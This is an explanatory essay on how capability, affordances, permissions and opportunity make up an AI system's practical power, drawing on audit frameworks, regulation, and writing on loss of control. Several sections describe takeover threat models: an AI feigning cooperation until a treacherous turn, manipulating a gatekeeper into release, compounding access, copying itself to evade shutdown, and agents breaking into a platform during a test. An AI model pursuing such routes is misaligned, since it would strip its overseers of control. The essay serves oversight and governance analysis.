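# Capability, Affordances and Opportunity: What Makes Up an AI System's Practical Power

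## What the three factors are

An AI system's practical power is what it can bring about in its present situation with what it has. This depends on three factors. Capability is what the system could do if someone prompted it well and equipped it adequately. Access, in a broad sense, includes permissions and resources such as money and computing power. Opportunity is whether circumstances at the time allow a given action to succeed. AI auditors, writers on catastrophic AI risk, and philosophers who study ability all separate these factors in some form, though they draw the lines in different places and sometimes use one word for two things.

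### One model in four situations

Suppose a company has a language model that writes clear English, writes working software and can plan a task over many steps. Its weights (the numbers that training has fixed) stay the same throughout. Only its situation changes:

- (a) The model's files sit on a disk, and no computer is running them.
- (b) The model answers employees' questions in a chat window.
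- (c) The model runs as an agent, a program that takes one action after another towards a goal, and it has the company's email, code and payment accounts. It may pay invoices of up to $5,000. A manager must approve anything larger, and she also goes through the day's payments every evening.
- (d) Everything is as in (c), but the manager is away for a week and nobody has taken over her work.

When the model stored on disk is deployed as a chatbot, it gains hardware that runs it and people who read what it writes. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, uses a similar example: a system in cold storage cannot act as a chatbot now, although it could if someone loaded it. (The paper distinguishes absolute, contextual and reachable capability, according to how much access one assumes.) The stored model lacks affordances, which are the resources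 and channels in the environment through which a system can affect the world. Internet access is the usual example, but an employee who acts on the chatbot's answers is also a channel.

The word "affordance" comes from the psychologist J.J. Gibson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) explains that he used it for the ways in which things lend themselves to action, such as an apple being edible or a trail being walkable. Writers on AI use the word slightly differently, for something that can be given to a system or taken away, like an employee's keys.

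The step from chatbot to agent is the largest, and it too involves no retraining. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of what it can add. A system with access to email infrastructure can use email to apply whatever skill it has at dealing with people. A system that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials can allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges, so some affordances let a system gain others.

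The agent also has permissions, which authorize it to use an affordance in a given way. An affordance and a permission can each exist without the other. In an example from Stix and colleagues, one system can read posts on a social media site but is not allowed to publish any. Another is allowed to publish but cannot currently use that permission because it has no access to the site.

How much a missing permission limits practical power depends on how the company enforces it. If the payment software rejects every transfer above $5,000 that the manager has not signed off, the agent cannot make one. If the limit exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions, the agent can make the transfer and merely may not. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* draws this line for operating systems, where a user who lacks a permission is disabled from acting, which is different from being prohibited. The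 AI literature often runs the two together. Stix and colleagues themselves first define permissions as what a system is authorized to do, then as what its developers have enabled it to do. (There is a further trap for readers who come from computer security, where "capabilities" can mean tokens that grant authorization. That is close to the opposite of the sense used here.)

When the manager leaves, the weights, accounts and permissions stay the same, but opportunity changes. Opportunity is a temporary state of the world in which an action can succeed that would fail at other times. Suppose the $5,000 limit is only a written rule, and on Monday the agent sends $40,000 to the wrong account. In a normal week, the manager would notice that evening and ask the bank to stop the transfer. This week, nobody looks until the money is gone. Her absence also removes some opportunities, because an honest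 $8,000 invoice that she would have approved in a minute now has to wait. It therefore makes sense to ask how much opportunity a system has for a particular action, but not how much it has in general.

Sharkey and colleagues do not treat opportunity as a separate factor. They define affordances as "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world", so they would count the manager's holiday as a change in affordances. This is simpler, but it puts a bank account that the agent holds for years in the same category as an absence of five working days.

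Whether the agent will misdirect any money also depends on its propensity, which is its tendency to do some of the things it can do rather than others. Sharkey and colleagues point to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which usually refused to write harmful content but would write it after a "jailbreak", a prompt built to get round the refusals. The model had the capability all along, but its propensity to refuse mostly hid it. Propensity is not a component of practical power as defined here, because an agent that would never send the $40,000 has the same power to send it as one that would.

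Philosophers have long drawn similar distinctions for human beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a trained tennis player at the service line, racquet in hand, with an equally good player who is miles from any court. Both have the general ability to serve, but only the player on the court has the specific ability. Clarke, in *Free Will and Abilities to Act*, describes a finer distinction from the philosopher Kadri Vihvelin. A "narrow" ability to play the guitar requires the skill and a mind and body fit to use it. A "wide" ability also requires the means and opportunity, with nothing outside the player in the way. You lack the wide ability if there is no guitar nearby, if the only guitar is in a locked closet, or if a bully will tackle you when you reach for it.

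The match with the company's model is close but not perfect. A sleeping guitarist still knows how to play, but on Vihvelin's scheme she lacks the narrow ability until she wakes up. The model on the disk looks much like the sleeping guitarist, so whether it "has" the capability to write software depends on whether "capability" means a stored skill or one that is ready for use. Auditors generally mean the stored skill.

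Accounts of ability also differ on whether the general or the specific kind is more basic. One proposal in the encyclopedia's survey defines specific ability as general ability plus something extra, such as an opportunity. A rival proposal defines general ability as having the specific ability under a certain range of circumstances. Capability is usually defined as what a system could do if well prompted and adequately equipped, which sounds more like the rival proposal. If that is right, capability is practical power in a different, better-supplied situation, and it is less obvious that anyone can measure it without first deciding which situations count.

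### Model and system

The four situations involve the same model but not the same system. Here, a system means the model plus its prompts, tools and databases. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the boundary between the two terms badly blurred. For today's neural networks, they propose that a model consists of trained parameters and their architecture, and that a system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from an environment and delivers outputs to it, and the configuration that joins the parts. Under these definitions, the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places ahead of the user's messages) and any database the model consults while running are outside the model. A small set of extra trained weights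 attached to the model is part of it.

The files on the disk are not an AI system under this definition. Sun and colleagues say that only a system interacts with an environment, and they cite the EU AI Act, which also treats models as components that need further parts, such as a user interface, to become systems. Sharkey and colleagues disagree and count a bare model as a system with no other parts.

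For the stored files, this is mostly a disagreement about labels. It matters more when deciding where an ability comes from. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a model with no skill at cyberattacks whose system prompt contains the documentation for attack software. The model can learn from the documentation, so the system may now be able to carry out attacks. The documentation is part of the system, so the system's capability has increased, but the model has only gained access to an outside resource. Even Sharkey and colleagues don't completely separate capabilities from affordances. They count scaffolding, the prompts and code that link model calls, as part of a system, and also list it among the things that determine the system's affordances.

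Courts have also had to distinguish between a model and the system built around it. Sun and colleagues describe the Chinese AlienChat case, in which the developers of a chat application were convicted of producing obscene material. The court placed the fault with the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that parts added at the system level had elicited the behaviour.

### Power to and power over

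The word "power" is also ambiguous, and was so long before AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) traces two traditions. One understands power as "power to", the capacity to bring things about. Thomas Hobbes took a person's power to be the present means to obtain some future good, and Hanna Pitkin noted that the word descends from Latin and French verbs for being able. The other tradition understands power as "power over" other people. Max Weber defined it as the chance of carrying out one's will despite resistance, and Robert Dahl held that person A has power over person B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Some theorists treat power over as a special case of power to, namely the capacity to impose one's will on others. Pitkin and others think that the two are different concepts and that merging them is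 a mistake.

Most writing on AI risk starts from "power to". *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) roughly defines power as whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals in a given environment, and this has become the common definition in the field. (For a formal version, Carlsmith refers readers to POWER, a measure by Turner and colleagues.) Money fits this definition well, since almost any goal is easier to reach with more of it. The password to one obsolete database fits poorly, because it helps very few agents with very few goals. The definition therefore covers generally useful things, while practical power concerns what one particular system can do, useful or not. For example, the company's agent has the practical power to delete last year's holiday calendar, which wouldn't count as power in Carlsmith's sense.

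Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, shows that blurring the two traditions leads to a faulty inference about AI. Power over others always comes at someone's expense, but people can gain power to do things without anyone losing it. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth, and the patients gain years in which to do things. The arguments that AI systems will seek power are about power to, so even if AI systems gain power, it does not follow without further steps that humans will lose it.

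Bales thinks such steps may well be available. A system might take scarce resources that people need, or use what it has gained to control people, either because their labour is useful or because they could switch it off. The payment account in the example gives the agent "power to". This becomes "power over" if the agent withholds a supplier's money until the supplier does what it asks.

### Why the split matters

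A system can become dangerous because someone trains a better model or because someone gives an existing model more access. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a developer might make a system a thousand times larger before understanding how similar systems behave at smaller scales, or might give a system unconstrained access to the internet or full administrative control of a supercomputing cluster. While a model trains on a fixed body of text, it can do almost nothing except output predictions, but what it could do once released may be growing fast. The company in the example gave an existing model more access when it turned its chatbot into an agent. A safety check done only when a new model comes out would miss that change, which is why Sharkey and colleagues want an audit whenever somebody proposes to widen a system's affordances.

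The change may also happen out of public view. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that systems used inside AI companies may be allowed to read, alter and run their own weights, training or oversight mechanisms, or those of their successors, with no one outside the company overseeing that access.

The split also bears on what to regulate. Stix and colleagues would prefer rules based on capabilities and propensities, but they find no agreement on which ones could lead to a loss of control over AI, or at what level. Officials can restrict access today. Stix and colleagues concede that a system with less access is less useful, and they expect commercial and military pressure to weaken the restrictions over time. Companies that follow the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* are to consider capabilities, propensities and affordances when they look for systemic risks.

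*Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (2026) turns the idea into a procedure. It starts from multiple-choice test questions about national security tasks, lists the affordances and permissions a system would need to act on the wrong answers, and removes those that the right answers do not require. This should work well where harmful actions need different affordances and permissions from useful ones. It would help less with the company's payment account, since the system needs the same access to pay the right supplier as the wrong one.

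There are four main views of how the factors fit together. The first treats capability and access as separate quantities, either of which can grow without the other. The second holds that capability leads to power, because a capable enough system will obtain the access it lacks. The third, more sociological view is that people and institutions grant AI systems most of their power and can withhold it. The fourth resembles the reasoning in a criminal case, holding that a catastrophe requires motive, means and opportunity together. The views differ on five questions: whether anyone can define capability without mentioning power; whether power, in the mathematical treatments, belongs to the agent or to its environment; whether speed, extra copies and computing power count as capability or as resources; whether capable systems in fact obtain access that nobody gave them; and how lasting access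 differs from a temporary opening.

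## The view that capability and access are separate quantities

On the first view, an AI system's capability and its access can each change while the other stays the same, so a company or regulator can govern access directly. The company with the payment agent has so far changed only the model's access. It would change only capability if it swapped in a better model and kept the same accounts and $5,000 limit.

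Separating capability from access is appealing largely because access is easier to check. To find out whether its agent can send $40,000 without the manager, the company can attempt such a transfer and see whether the payment software rejects it. But a hundred failed attempts to talk a supplier's clerk into revealing a password wouldn't show that the agent can't do it, because a better prompt might succeed. More generally, Sharkey and colleagues argue that tests of behaviour can show that a system has an ability but cannot conclusively show that it lacks one. Access is also easier to change. An administrator can revoke a login in a minute, whereas removing a skill from a trained model takes more training, which isn't guaranteed to work.

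### From training to effects

Sharkey and colleagues wrote their framework at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The framework starts with a system's effects on the world and works backwards. Those effects come from the system's behaviours, meaning what it does and in what context. Behaviours depend on the system's affordances and on its capabilities and propensities. The capabilities come from the algorithm that the network has learned to carry out, which in turn depends on the training process, the computing power and the data.

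Affordances depend on deployment design (who can use which functions, and when) and on security, since a stolen model may gain access that its developer never intended. A research team that doubles the training compute changes what the system does by raising its capability, while a product manager who switches on web browsing does so by expanding its affordances. That is a good reason to treat the two factors separately and to use different audits for training and deployment decisions.

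The framework then defines three sets of things a system could do. Absolute capabilities are everything it could do with some possible set of affordances, whether or not it could ever obtain them. Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now with the affordances it has. Reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus whatever it could do with affordances it could eventually obtain. The contextual set lies inside the reachable set, which lies inside the absolute set.

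| Situation | Contextual | Reachable | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot in cold storage: can it chat? | No | No | Yes |
| A system that knows how to browse but has no internet access: can it browse? | No | Only if it can get a connection | Yes |
| A system that cannot add six-digit numbers but can browse: can it add them? | No | Yes, by finding an online calculator | Yes |

Chatting isn't even a reachable capability for the chatbot in storage, because someone else has to load it. The addition example, which uses GPT-4, is less clear-cut. Sharkey and colleagues class addition as reachable because the system must first navigate to a calculator, but one could argue that the calculator is already among its present affordances because it has a browser. The boundary between contextual and reachable capabilities therefore depends on how many steps a system may take before its situation counts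 as a new one.

Sharkey and colleagues call absolute capability and affordances "orthogonal". By definition, absolute capability already covers every possible set of affordances, so giving a system another affordance cannot change it. Orthogonality also implies that a more capable system need not have more access, which is an empirical claim that could turn out false.

Even if both halves of this view are true, nobody can divide a system's practical power into parts due to capability and access. A rectangle's length and width can vary independently, but it makes no sense to ask how much of its area comes from its width. Similarly, a payment account adds a great deal to a model's power if the model understands invoices, but very little otherwise. Sharkey and colleagues accept this, and want auditing to increase with either capability or access.

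The audit they want before each expansion of access includes a risk assessment and tests, and it covers four kinds of change:

- distribution, or how many people and other systems the AI system interacts with;
- tools, interfaces and scaffolding;
- online training, in which a system learns from live interactions and so can affect the world before anyone has released it;
- guardrails, such as a rule that an agent must ask a human before it goes online, spends money, starts new copies of itself or runs code.

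They also want developers to release systems in stages, perhaps to trusted evaluators first and the public last, with an audit before each stage. Applied literally, the proposal would require an audit for every new plug-in, so an auditor would need a way to tell small expansions of access from large ones.

### Regulating access first

Stix and colleagues, also at Apollo Research, built on this separation in 2025. They gave three reasons why officials could not yet regulate capability instead.

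There was no agreement on which capabilities and propensities matter. Stix and colleagues compared the EU's code of practice with the *International AI Safety Report*, both of which came out of large consultations. Both documents cover deception, self-replication, AI research and a system's awareness of its own situation. The report also includes persuasion, offensive hacking and several others, while the code includes additions such as power-seeking, which Stix and colleagues would class as a behaviour.

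Even when the lists included the same items, researchers disagreed about what those items covered. For example, they disputed whether a system must be able to copy itself before "autonomous replication and adaptation" could lead to a loss of control. Google DeepMind first grouped deceptive alignment, in which a system only appears to share its developers' goals, with other risks of deception and persuasion, but later treated it as a separate research area.

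No one had established how much of a capability is too much, either. Anthropic set one threshold at the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Google DeepMind set a comparable threshold at a system that people have already used to speed up AI development substantially. Unlike Anthropic's threshold, which describes a skill, Google DeepMind's describes an effect that also depends on whether anyone has put the system to work on AI research, so a threshold meant to measure capability partly measures access.

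Stix and colleagues add that thresholds are usually set for one capability at a time, so they would miss a system with moderate levels of two capabilities that are dangerous together.

Their alternative is to assess three things outside the system: deployment context, affordances and permissions. Deployment context is the system's use and its setting. A system that transcribes archive documents for the military and one that helps select military targets share a setting, but a malfunction in the targeting system would do far more damage. Stix and colleagues suggest looking for high stakes in critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research. They would reject some deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

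For each affordance, the deployer asks whether the task needs it and what could result from each action it enables, then limits it with permissions. Permissions follow the principle of least privilege, a long-standing rule in computer security that users get only the rights their job requires. If the company's agent only pays invoices, it should lose its access to the code accounts.

These are good reasons to start with access, but they are not evidence that access and capability are independent. They would also hold if the two were closely linked and access were easier to see. Using the framework still requires some estimates of capability. For example, a deployer who lists what an email account enables has to decide whether the agent could use it to deceive a clerk.

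The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists capabilities, propensities and affordances as sources of risk. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the chapter requires providers to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The law firm BCLP cites examples from the chapter's appendix, which classes the ability to evade human oversight as a capability, and lawlessness and unreliable performance as propensities.

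CSET's phrase "model affordances" fits awkwardly with the distinction between a model and a system, because the provider of a model often has no say over which accounts and tools a customer later connects to the model.

### Loosening access by rule

A prescribing pilot in Utah changes an AI system's access on a schedule. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the state approved a system from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) gives the details. For the first 100 patients, a licensed physician must approve each prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards each day. After that, physicians review a sample each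 week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

None of these steps requires changing the model. The system gains a permission when physicians stop approving prescriptions in advance, and it faces a weaker check when they move from daily reviews to weekly samples.

Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. If that rate held and each patient received one prescription, physicians would disagree with fewer than 4 of the first 100 prescriptions and could stop all of those. They would disagree with fewer than 20 of the next 500, but they would review these only after the prescriptions had gone out. After that, they would catch only the mistakes that fell into the sample they reviewed. More of the system's mistakes would therefore reach patients, even though its skill at dermatology had not changed.

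Other limits stay in place throughout. The system can choose only from preapproved treatment pathways, and it cannot prescribe oral drugs or treat severe acne.

The permission comes from more than one authority, so an AI system can have one permission it needs and lack another. Utah's Office of AI Policy can adjust how a rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period, but according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it must do so together with the agency that regulates the industry. State agreements cannot waive federal requirements. In comments to ASCO AI in Oncology, Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked whether the system counts as a medical device and whether it needed federal review before the pilot began.

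Utah had already used a similar schedule for Doctronic's system, which renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes how physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Before the acne pilot began, the consumer group Public Citizen objected in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that such designs make human review episodic instead of continuous.

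Reaching a set number of patients is a fairly weak reason to loosen oversight. Sharkey and colleagues want each new stage of a release to begin only if someone has judged it safe. A hundred reviewed prescriptions provide some evidence, but someone still has to judge whether the next stage is safe.

The pilot fits the view unusually well because the system has almost no way to affect its own access. Getting better at recognising acne would not let it add a drug to the menu. The company's agent has email and code accounts, which may give it ways to affect its own access.

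### Cutting capability instead

Restricting access works only while somebody controls it. A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up that control, because nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Anyone with the hardware can then connect the model to whatever tools they like.

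The Chinese company Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's capability for cyberattacks before releasing the model's weights. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), from the environments in which the model practised tasks during reinforcement learning. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without these cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, but they removed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, K3, which had solved 33.3%.

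Moonshot said it only wanted to avoid publishing weights that were more capable of cyberattacks than the models already freely available. By its count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%. Moonshot's model would have beaten that score without the cuts, but the released version does not.

K3.1 Pro still scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A model that can write and debug software well has much of what it needs to find flaws in other people's software, which probably helps explain why K3.1 Pro kept so much of its hacking skill. Restricting access can separate these uses more cleanly, by letting an agent edit the company's own code but not connect to other people's servers.

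However, a reduced skill stays reduced wherever the weights are copied, at least until someone trains the model further. Moonshot also reduced a specific capability without waiting for researchers to agree on a threshold, which weakens the argument for addressing capability later.

### How capability obtains access

The claim that capability and access are independent is weakest for reachable capability. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system whose only contact with the outside world is a terminal where researchers talk to it. A sufficiently capable system might manipulate the researchers into giving it internet access, while a weak one would stay confined. Both start with the same affordances, so only the difference in capability explains why the stronger system can reach far more.

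They also expect that capability and affordances "may become positively correlated" when capability is high. Expensive and capable systems attract thieves and are more likely to be able to copy themselves out of the developer's computers. Stix and colleagues describe a more ordinary route, in which people give capable systems more access because they benefit from doing so. The company in the example would probably not have given its payment account to a model that couldn't read an invoice.

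Capability and access can be correlated and still be separate quantities, as height and weight are. Because of the correlation, a system's access may change in practice even when a regulator's rules hold it fixed. Systems have already obtained access that nobody gave them. For example, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

Stix and colleagues allow for this. They ask deployers to consider that future systems may manipulate poorly informed users into granting further affordances and permissions. They also warn of a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has enough capability and access to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong, or could obtain that access by itself. Whether a system could obtain the access depends on its skill, so anyone who wants to know whether society has reached this state needs the kind of estimate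 that the framework was designed to work around. (Some theorists go further and treat an affordance as a relation between an environment and an agent's abilities, in which case no one could list a system's affordances without knowing its abilities.)

### Affordances in combination

Access can grow in unexpected ways even when capability stays fixed. Suppose the company's agent may pay any supplier on an approved list. Later, someone also lets it edit the list, because keeping the bank details up to date is tedious. Neither right alone would let the agent pay someone who isn't on the list, but with both it can add anyone and then pay them. Companies often divide these duties between two employees for the same reason.

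Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a general version. The model starts with a set of items, which may be AI models, tools, software services or processes that involve people. It adds rules of the form "whoever has everything in S also gets T". To find the closure of a starting set A, written cl(A), one applies the rules again and again until nothing new appears. An agent that starts with A can achieve a goal exactly when the goal is in cl(A). Now take two harmless items, u₁ and u₂, one forbidden item, f, and the single rule that u₁ and u₂ together give f. Then:

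cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

Each item passes a safety check on its own, but the two together fail. A diagram whose arrows each lead from one item to one other item cannot represent this without artificial extra nodes, so a check based on such a diagram can miss the combined failure.

The theorem is small, and Spera concedes that security researchers have studied this kind of privilege escalation for decades. But the formal version lets auditors quickly compute the closure of a particular configuration, provided somebody has written down the rules. A dangerous rule may be missing because nobody thought of it.

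Spera also examined 900 multi-tool runs from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed several items at once. This shows that such dependencies are common, but not that they are often dangerous. In Spera's own example of a trip to Paris, booking a flight needs both a price and a visa check. (Spera works for a company, Minerva CQ, and has a provisional patent on the methods.)

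A rule in this scheme can also combine a skill with an affordance. A system that writes persuasively and has an email account might obtain a password, which might then open a server. Reachable capability then looks like the closure of skills and affordances under these rules, so an auditor who lists only the affordances omits the skills that the rules also take as inputs.

An audit of each expansion would catch the problem with the supplier list if the auditor considered the new access right together with all the old ones, but not if she asked only whether editing bank details is safe. Stix and colleagues mostly frame their advice around one affordance at a time, though they also ask deployers to test for failures that could spread across connected systems. They object to capability thresholds for ignoring combinations, but a list of affordances can ignore them too.

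Companies' ordinary procedures can make this worse. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public documents to model a typical AI company that lets coding agents work on its own systems. In their model, code reviewers judge individual changes but not their combined effect. They also found that the published frameworks give someone the authority to expand a deployment temporarily before an audit, but name nobody with the authority to reduce a deployment. Someone inside the companies may have that authority. If not, access would tend to grow through a series of reasonable decisions.

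### Drawing the line elsewhere

Rules for each tool would also be too detailed and would soon go out of date, so *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) lists actions instead. Several search products let an agent take much the same action, while a single connector to the code-hosting platform GitHub lets it both read proposed changes and commit code.

The Agentic Risk & Capability (ARC) framework, developed in Singapore for organisations that use AI agents, defines capabilities as the actions a system can carry out by itself with the tools and resources it has, such as searching the internet, running code and making business transactions. It defines affordances as the system's components and design, including its tools, instructions, memory, access controls and the language model itself. Sharkey and colleagues count the model's skill as a capability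 and internet access as an affordance, so the two frameworks classify both differently.

ARC's capabilities are close to what Sharkey and colleagues call contextual capabilities, which cannot be independent of access because access is part of their definition. The match isn't exact, since Khoo and colleagues also list planning, which a system can do without any outside resource.

The choice of definition can affect what a rule requires. Suppose the company promises its insurer an audit whenever its agent's "capabilities" increase. Under ARC's definition, it must arrange an audit when the agent gets a payment account. If "capabilities" means absolute capabilities, the company doesn't have to arrange one until it changes the agent itself, for example by installing a better model.

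## The view that capability brings power with it

Many writers on catastrophic AI risk expect restrictions on access to matter less as AI systems become more capable. They agree that a system with no affordances can do nothing, but they think a sufficiently capable system could start with a few and obtain the rest. Its access on the first day would then be a poor guide to its practical power a year later. In the terms of Sharkey and colleagues, its reachable capability would far exceed what it could do at the start.

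The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for this view at length in *Superintelligence* (2014), as do Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Both books are mainly about superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task, so they apply less directly to systems like the company's payment agent.

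### Turning skills into resources

Bostrom lists six skills that would especially help an AI system trying to take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, they are strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, making money and improving its own intelligence. Bostrom calls a skill a "superpower" only when a system's ability at it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined.

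A system would not need all six at the start, because it could use some to get others. For example, one that was very good at AI research could give itself the social skills it lacked. A commenter in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion suggested that a system could also make money through hacking or ordinary business. With plenty of money, it could probably get researchers to improve it, even if it was only as persuasive as a human. Its capability would then give it access to money, which it could use to become more capable.

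In Bostrom's takeover scenario, researchers build a system that helps improve itself, and it gradually takes over most of that work. It then plans in secret while behaving well, escapes human control if necessary, and finally acts openly. Much of the growth in capability comes before the escape, so a regulator who watched only for new accounts and permissions might notice nothing until the system could already get them on its own.

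Bostrom also argues that a fairly low level of skill would eventually be enough to take over much of the accessible universe, and that humanity has already reached that level. But this threshold applies to a "wise singleton", an agent that is patient, careful about existential risks, internally coordinated and without opponents. For an AI system inside a company, the people who can revoke its access are potential opponents, and the low threshold doesn't show that it could get past them.

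### Why a small channel might be enough

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers cannot make a superintelligent system both useful and safe by confining it. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an essay on their book's companion site, If Anyone Builds It, they imagine a system that is allowed to talk to only one person, Alice. Its developers hope to get new technology from it, so Alice has to carry out steps that she doesn't fully understand. The system can then act in the world through her, even if it never deceives her into letting it out.

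People who hold this view think a smart enough system could persuade people to release it. Yudkowsky once played the AI in a private chat with someone who stood to lose $20 by releasing him, and that person released him. This is weak evidence that an AI could persuade a trained security team with more at stake, though Yudkowsky had only human persuasive ability and a smarter system might have more.

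The argument about Alice is convincing for inventions that nobody can check, but less so for narrower work. An agent that can pay only approved suppliers, up to $5,000 at a time, is useful to the company, and the payment software limits the damage the agent can do. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that nobody builds superintelligence to pay invoices. They also note that AI companies are already connecting their systems to the internet, email and calendars because it makes money, and they expect a company that held back to lose to a more reckless one.

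*Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?* describes how an AI system could stop depending on people. The system could use human computers and machines for as long as it needed them, then use existing robots to build better robot factories, or existing DNA synthesis laboratories to make its own biotechnology. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* includes a scenario that doesn't require superhuman intelligence, in which human-level AI systems become dangerous by quickly rivalling human civilisation in total population and resources.

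### The argument in steps

The reasoning behind these scenarios goes roughly as follows:

1. A capable planner finds uses for small affordances, including uses that nobody intended.
2. Some of these uses yield further affordances, such as a password, some money or a helpful person.
3. The new affordances have uses of their own, so the gains compound.
4. The gains compound faster than people notice them and withdraw access.
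5. In the end, the system's remaining limits are no longer those that its makers set.

Human fraudsters often use one affordance to obtain another, but most do not gain control of the banks they defraud, because somebody notices and closes the account. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that people will notice too late when an AI system does the same.

A simple model, borrowed from the study of epidemics, makes this claim more precise. Let R be the average number of new affordances that a system gains through each one it has before somebody withdraws it. A system that starts with A affordances gains about A × R in the first round, A × R² in the second, and so on. If R stays below 1, the total over all rounds approaches

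A / (1 − R).

With R = 0.8, a system that starts with one affordance ends up with about five, and a system that starts with ten ends up with about fifty, so a company that cuts initial access by nine tenths also cuts the eventual total by nine tenths. With R = 1.2, the gains keep growing. The system that starts with one affordance reaches a given rate of gain only about 13 rounds later than the one that starts with ten, so restricting initial access mainly delays the gains.

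More capability would tend to raise R, and better monitoring would lower it. But the model leaves out that some affordances are worth far more than others, that the easy ones may run out, and that people can withdraw many at once, for example by switching the system off. Switching it off would no longer work if the system had copied itself to computers its developer didn't control, so an early escape would matter more than most other gains.

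### Whether people would notice in time

Bostrom expects people to notice the danger too late, mainly because a system may behave well while it is weak. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book, he describes a world in which self-driving cars and military robots cause fewer accidents as they become smarter. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a more general system in a closed environment, see only cooperation, and let it out. Once the system is strong enough, it stops cooperating, which Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn".

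In this scenario, the system can wait for people to grant it access, so it doesn't need to gain access faster than they can revoke it. But to look harmless while it waits, it must avoid conspicuous thefts and sudden purchases, which may be the quickest ways to gain resources.

Other writers put more weight on speed. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, described a system that improves itself and so becomes better at making further improvements. It warned that the resulting burst of gains could outstrip "our ability to anticipate and react", as Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports. *If Anyone Builds It* similarly claims that nobody could pull the plug in time, because a smart AI would escape before anyone knew there was a problem. A post on the Oxford University Press blog about Bostrom's book adds that a superintelligent agent could foresee an attempt to switch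 it off and take precautions.

One participant in the reading group worried about an AI that only traded shares, but did it so well that it acquired a large part of the world's wealth. Another replied that governments would sooner close the stock markets, or make traders turn up in person and sign on paper, than let one actor become so dominant. That seems plausible if everyone can see the AI's winnings, but less so if it spreads them over thousands of accounts or if the profits go to people with the influence to keep the markets open.

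### Humans, chimpanzees and mice

Bostrom and others often support the view by comparing species. In the usual version, given on the Oxford Martin School's page on *Superintelligence* (2014), gorillas are stronger than humans, but their fate now depends more on humans than on themselves because humans have cleverer brains. If machines became much cleverer than people, people's fate might depend on the machines.

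Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled the fate of mice. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of the book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who makes a similar point about elephants and mice. He adds that brains grew much more before humans appeared than afterwards, but the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power. If Carlsmith and Davis are right, large differences in intelligence can make almost no difference to power, and something particular to the human case needs explaining.

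In *Better without AI*, David Chapman attributes human power to culture. He argues that for hundreds of thousands of years humans had the intelligence but were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Powerful technologies began to accumulate only in the last few thousand years, and the industrial revolution almost certainly didn't happen because people were born cleverer. Chapman probably overstates how weak early humans were. As a participant in the reading group pointed out, Palaeolithic people used stone tools, clothing and fire to live in new climates, and they spread across the planet while chimpanzees did not. But those tools, clothes and fires are also technologies, which people learned to make from one another.

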